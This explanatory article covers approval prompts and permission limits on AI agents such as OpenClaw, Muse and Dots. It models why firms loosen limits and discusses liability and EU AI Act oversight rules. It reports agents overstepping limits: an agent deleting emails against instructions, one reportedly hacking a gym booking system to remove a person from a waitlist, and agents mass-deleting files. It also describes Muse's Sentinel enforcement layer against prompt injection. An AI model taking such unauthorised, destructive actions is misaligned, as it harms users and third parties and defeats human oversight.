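Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to ask first. She thought it had lost her instruction when it condensed the history of a long session. The instruction was only text the model had read, and nothing in the harness enforced it.

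*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes a case in which the agent reportedly removed someone else from a waiting list. An approval prompt would have gone to the agent's owner, so it would have protected that person only if the owner had cared about them.

OpenClaw's developers have since put a lot of work into security, with support from OpenAI, where one of them now runs a team. In one month, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on its marketplace for extensions. About 460 of these, almost two thirds, were appeals from people whose extensions an automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

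### What Muse and Dots still confirm

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Both agents work on their own cloud computers and continue after the user closes the app.

| Agent | What it may do without asking | What it still confirms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Whatever its owner allows, which can include running commands and changing files | Whatever its owner has set it to confirm |
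| Muse | Browse, compare products and carry out less sensitive tasks that the user has already authorised | Sensitive actions, including sending an email and every purchase |
| Dots | Research, create documents and carry out tasks that the user has cleared in advance | Signing in to a site with a saved password, and every purchase |

The confirmations cover less than they may seem to. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse can fill in forms and negotiate for the user, so it may have settled most of a deal before it asks for permission to pay. Once a user has let a dot sign in to a site, it stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), so one approval covers many later visits.

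Purchases have stricter rules. Muse needs separate approval for each one, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). With Dots, the user reviews the items and the total, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

Meta enforces Muse's limits outside the agent itself. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, says Meta's staff had let Muse run unattended with their inboxes and calendars, which "didn't always work out as planned". They then designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack. Muse can't see real passwords, and everything it does on the internet goes through a separate system called Sentinel, which can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Unlike Yue's instruction, Sentinel doesn't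 depend on Muse retaining what the user said.

Rivalry probably affected these launches. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents Dots as a response to Muse. But three weeks is too short to build such a product, so Muse more likely influenced the timing or marketing than the basic design. OpenAI had delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day earlier, so it was still willing to hold back a release.

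Meta and OpenAI started with tighter rules than OpenClaw's and offered easier set-up and stronger isolation, which suggests that freedom for the agent was not decisive. They were also selling to people with less technical knowledge, who may want easy set-up and isolation more than a freer agent. Complaints about prompts did influence Meta. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried about people approving requests by reflex, and so reserved prompts for the more sensitive actions.

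The short time it takes to confirm a purchase may explain why purchases still need approval. A shopper who buys three things a week and takes eight seconds to confirm each one spends 24 seconds a week on approvals, while a programmer could lose nearly half an hour to prompts in one long session. The shopper also gets much more protection from each prompt, because people notice a wrong price more easily than a dangerous command.

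This rule may not last. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their shopping over time. If OpenAI drops the confirmation after publishing low rates of mistaken purchases, better safeguards would be the likely reason. Rivalry would be more plausible if OpenAI drops it shortly after Meta does, with no new evidence of safety.

### When loosening pays for the firm but not for everyone

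A firm can gain from loosening a limit even when the total harm exceeds the total benefit. In an invented example, loosening earns a firm $2 million a year and adds $2.5 million of expected harm. The firm bears $1 million of that harm through refunds, repairs and lost customers, and its users and other people bear $1.5 million.

| | Effect of loosening |
|---|---|
| Firm's earnings | +$2.0 million |
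| Harm the firm bears | −$1.0 million |
| Net effect on the firm | +$1.0 million |
| Harm to everyone else | −$1.5 million |
| Total | −$0.5 million |

The firm loosens the limit because it comes out $1 million ahead, although the firm and everyone else together end up $0.5 million worse off. In general, a firm will loosen a limit when its gain $g$ exceeds its share $s$ of the harm $h$, or $g > sh$. Loosening leaves everyone as a whole worse off when $g < h$. Here the firm bears 40% of the harm, and it would keep the limit only if it bore more than 80%.

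The example leaves out any benefit users get beyond what they pay. If they saved time worth $0.7 million, loosening the limit would leave the total $0.2 million better. Loosening would also be worthwhile, even without the saved time, if a reviewing model cut the added harm from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. An outsider who sees only that a firm has loosened a limit can't tell which of these situations it is in.

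Nothing so far requires a rival. To add one, suppose that only $0.5 million of the $2 million comes from new business, and that the firm takes the other $1.5 million from its competitor. If both firms loosen, these transfers cancel out. Each cell shows the change in the first firm's profit:

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the limit | 0 | −$1.5 million |
| Firm loosens | +$1.0 million | −$0.5 million |

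The firm does better if it loosens its limit, whether or not its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both loosen, and each ends up $0.5 million worse off than if neither had. A firm without a rival would keep the limit, because by loosening it the firm would gain only the $0.5 million of new business and bear $1 million of harm.

For real products, it therefore matters whether looser limits attract new work or mainly move customers between companies. The figures for Codex, Copilot and Kiro don't show which happens. Another assumption in the model is that customers prefer the looser product, but a customer who bears much of the harm may prefer the stricter one.

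### Administrators, liability and accidents

Business customers are the most immediate source of pressure in the other direction. An employee who turns off prompts saves their own time, but the employer bears most of the damage if something goes wrong. An administrator has to consider both. GitHub lets administrators block Copilot's "Allow All" mode and either keep or disable assisted permissions (GitHub, 2026). It has a reason to maintain strict options because they help it sell to cautious companies. The many organisations that keep fixed workflows are evidence of this demand.

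Defaults can weaken this pressure. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says Dots became available to eligible large organisations on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. An eligible organisation whose administrator overlooked the change therefore got access to Dots without choosing it.

Liability makes firms pay for more of the harm they cause. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. While that decision concerned the company using the software, the EU's new Product Liability Directive also covers software makers, who can be liable for a defective product even if they weren't careless. EU countries must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

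The directive covers the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. Even in the EU, those notes would probably count as professional data, unlike a family's photographs. Victims must also show that the product was defective, which may be difficult if they approved the agent's action.

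In the example with one firm, the firm would keep its limit only if outsiders recovered more than two thirds of their $1.5 million in losses. If half of those losses were too small to be worth a claim, liability alone wouldn't be enough.

Publicity can add to the pressure. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's allegation against Claude Code. At about 466 files a second, nobody could have intervened once the deletion began, though a prior check, a sandbox or a backup might have helped. News reports don't establish how often such accidents happen, and the number of reports would rise with the number of users even if agents were becoming safer. But a company that wants to avoid bad publicity has a reason to prevent the most dramatic failures, however often they happen.

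Companies can also make attacks harder or mistakes less harmful without restoring approval prompts. Meta pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one Muse user. Its payment partner offers free returns on eligible purchases, which reduces the harm from an unwanted order. Other businesses can impose their own limits. Steele notes that some retailers ban agents from their sites, so an agent can't shop there even if its user and developer allow it.

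### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers then agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

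Most uses of coding tools and personal agents, such as renaming files or buying a television, fall outside these categories, even when the agent acts alone. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, and a developer that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. It also mentions the danger that people will rely too heavily on a machine's output. Suppose an agent rejects 480 of 500 job applicants. Having a recruiter examine the 40 closest cases, with the reasons beside them and the ability to reverse any decision, may serve the law's purpose better than having the recruiter click "approve" 480 times. The clicks would give the developer a record of human approval,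 but they wouldn't show that anyone had read the applications.
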